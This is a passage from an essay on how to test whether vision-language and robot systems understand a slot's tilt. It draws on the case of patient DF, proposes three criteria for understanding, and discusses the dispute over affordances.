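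Even then, B might not have DF's problem. A probe might find the tilt in the VLM backbone, which would mean the system encodes it but does not use it to state or match the angle. If the probe finds nothing there, the arm may be getting the tilt from a separate image encoder, as it could in InstructVLA.

System C has roughly the reverse pattern, which might suggest optic ataxia, but a clumsy arm would produce the same scores. If C still can't post or match when the instruction gives the tilt, its scores on those tasks are weak evidence about its vision. If it can, the arm is capable of the movement, and the information C uses to state the tilt is not guiding the arm. If C's matching error had been 6 degrees instead of 42, we would already know that it can turn the card accurately and that the problem is specific to posting.

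System D's score stays the same when the image is removed, so the experimenter should look at its responses. If D says "90" every time, with or without the image, its answer does not depend on the tilt, though it may still use the picture for other things, such as the colour of the door. If its answers change whenever the slot turns, it may be counting degrees anticlockwise. If D had instead scored 20 in both conditions, luck could not plausibly explain its score without the image, given the balanced tilts and the number of trials. The experimenter would then have to find out how information about the tilt was leaking to D before drawing any conclusion about vision.

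### Three criteria for understanding

The scores don't settle whether a system understands what it sees, because people mean different things by understanding.

One criterion is that the output follows the image. System A meets it for all three responses, while B and C meet it for one each. Meeting it seems necessary for visual understanding, but it is not enough. A short program that finds the longest edge in a picture and prints its angle would also meet it, and few people would say that the program understands the slot.

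A more demanding criterion is that the same visual content can guide several kinds of response. A person who sees how a slot is tilted can describe the tilt, match it, post a card through the slot or pick out a parallel one. DF does not meet this criterion for tilt. The edge-finding program could meet it if someone connected it to a motor, so the best evidence would come from a response the system had not practised, such as choosing the parallel slot.

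A reasonable test would require all of these responses to agree and to change together when the slot turns. Requiring a single internal representation behind them would be too strict. On Goodale and Milner's theory, healthy people use different representations for perceiving a slot and for posting a card through it, yet they understand how slots are tilted.

*Acting on What You are Perceiving* argues that perception and action do share one representation in complex tasks. It cites an experiment with a version of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which shapes at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. People either stated the distance to the end of the line or threw a beanbag there, and the illusion affected both responses about equally. The result fits a shared representation, but, as with patient MS, the illusion could also have arisen before perception and action separated.

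Information can also get from one channel to another indirectly. Hesse and Schenk mention an earlier study in which DF did better at a perceptual task when the experimenters told her to imagine making the movement. She may have used her preserved control of action to work out an answer she could not get by looking. A system that can state the tilt only after simulating posting the card would meet the criterion indirectly, so it is better to treat this criterion as a matter of degree.

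The third criterion is that the system causally uses an internal representation, which the editing experiment tests directly. $\pi_{0.5}$ seems to meet it for the place of a moved object, since blocking the route through the image tokens eliminated its few successful reaches. But its arm usually went to the wrong place, so it mostly failed the criterion that the output follows the image. The edge-finding program meets the causal criterion because it stores the angle as a number, and changing that number changes what it prints. Causal use helps explain how a system produces its answers, but even a very simple system can have it.

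If a system met all three criteria in new scenes and with a response it had not practised, we could reasonably say that it understands the slot's tilt. This would be a modest claim, since the system might not understand what slots are for.

### Could posting be enough?

Whether DF's accurate posting of the card already counts as a kind of understanding depends partly on a dispute about affordances. The psychologist James Gibson used this word for the actions that things make possible for an animal. For example, a chair affords sitting to someone who can sit.

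Hansen (2024), in *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, describes a disagreement over whether DF uses affordances when she grasps objects. DF could pick up objects well, but she did not hold them by the part best suited to their use, such as the handle of a hammer. Carey and colleagues conclude that she does not use affordances in grasping, because she is not guided by what objects are for. Young distinguishes affordances that guide the movement itself from those that depend on an object's function, and thinks that DF perceives only the first kind. Hansen finds Young's account more credible. Another patient, IG, had the opposite difficulty. She could identify what an object was for and mime actions well, but could not locate and grasp it properly.

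Both sides agree on what DF can do, so their dispute is largely about how broadly to use the word "affordance". Young's distinction still helps interpret a robot's score. Accurate posting is evidence that the system has the information it needs to turn the card, but not that it recognises the slot as something to post cards through.

DF's accuracy with the bar on the monitor supports this reading. She was following instructions, and she probably knew it was a screen, but the result shows that accurate turning does not require an opening that the card could go through.

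Gibson went further and said that, for people who live in a community with a postal system, a postbox affords mailing letters. Hansen thinks this may attribute too much to perception, and that people may instead infer what a postbox is for from what they know. A robot could guide its card into the slot perfectly without knowing anything about the post.

To test for more than guidance, the experimenter could show the robot two slots, only one wide enough for the card, and ask it to post the card. A robot with only movement-guiding information might line the card up with the narrow slot and then fail to get it in. Choosing the wide slot would be better evidence that the robot had registered which slot it could use. But the robot might have learned to prefer wide dark rectangles, so some trials should include a wide slot painted on a solid panel, with shadows and a second camera view to show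 that it is flat.

Action alone could therefore show that a system uses an object's tilt, and well-designed choices between actions could show that it registers what it can do with the object. But posting a card through the slot does not by itself meet the several-channels criterion, so it would support a narrower kind of understanding than most people have in mind.

Angle errors, probes and edits measure how a system uses visual information, so a system could meet all three criteria and still have no conscious visual experience. Hansen's argument is about affordances that people consciously experience, though Hansen allows that people may perceive many others without awareness. On Young's account, DF is not conscious of the affordances that guide her hand. Researchers who think that DF has no experience of the slot's tilt rely on her reports as well as her behaviour, but a VLM's reports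 about what it sees are much weaker evidence.
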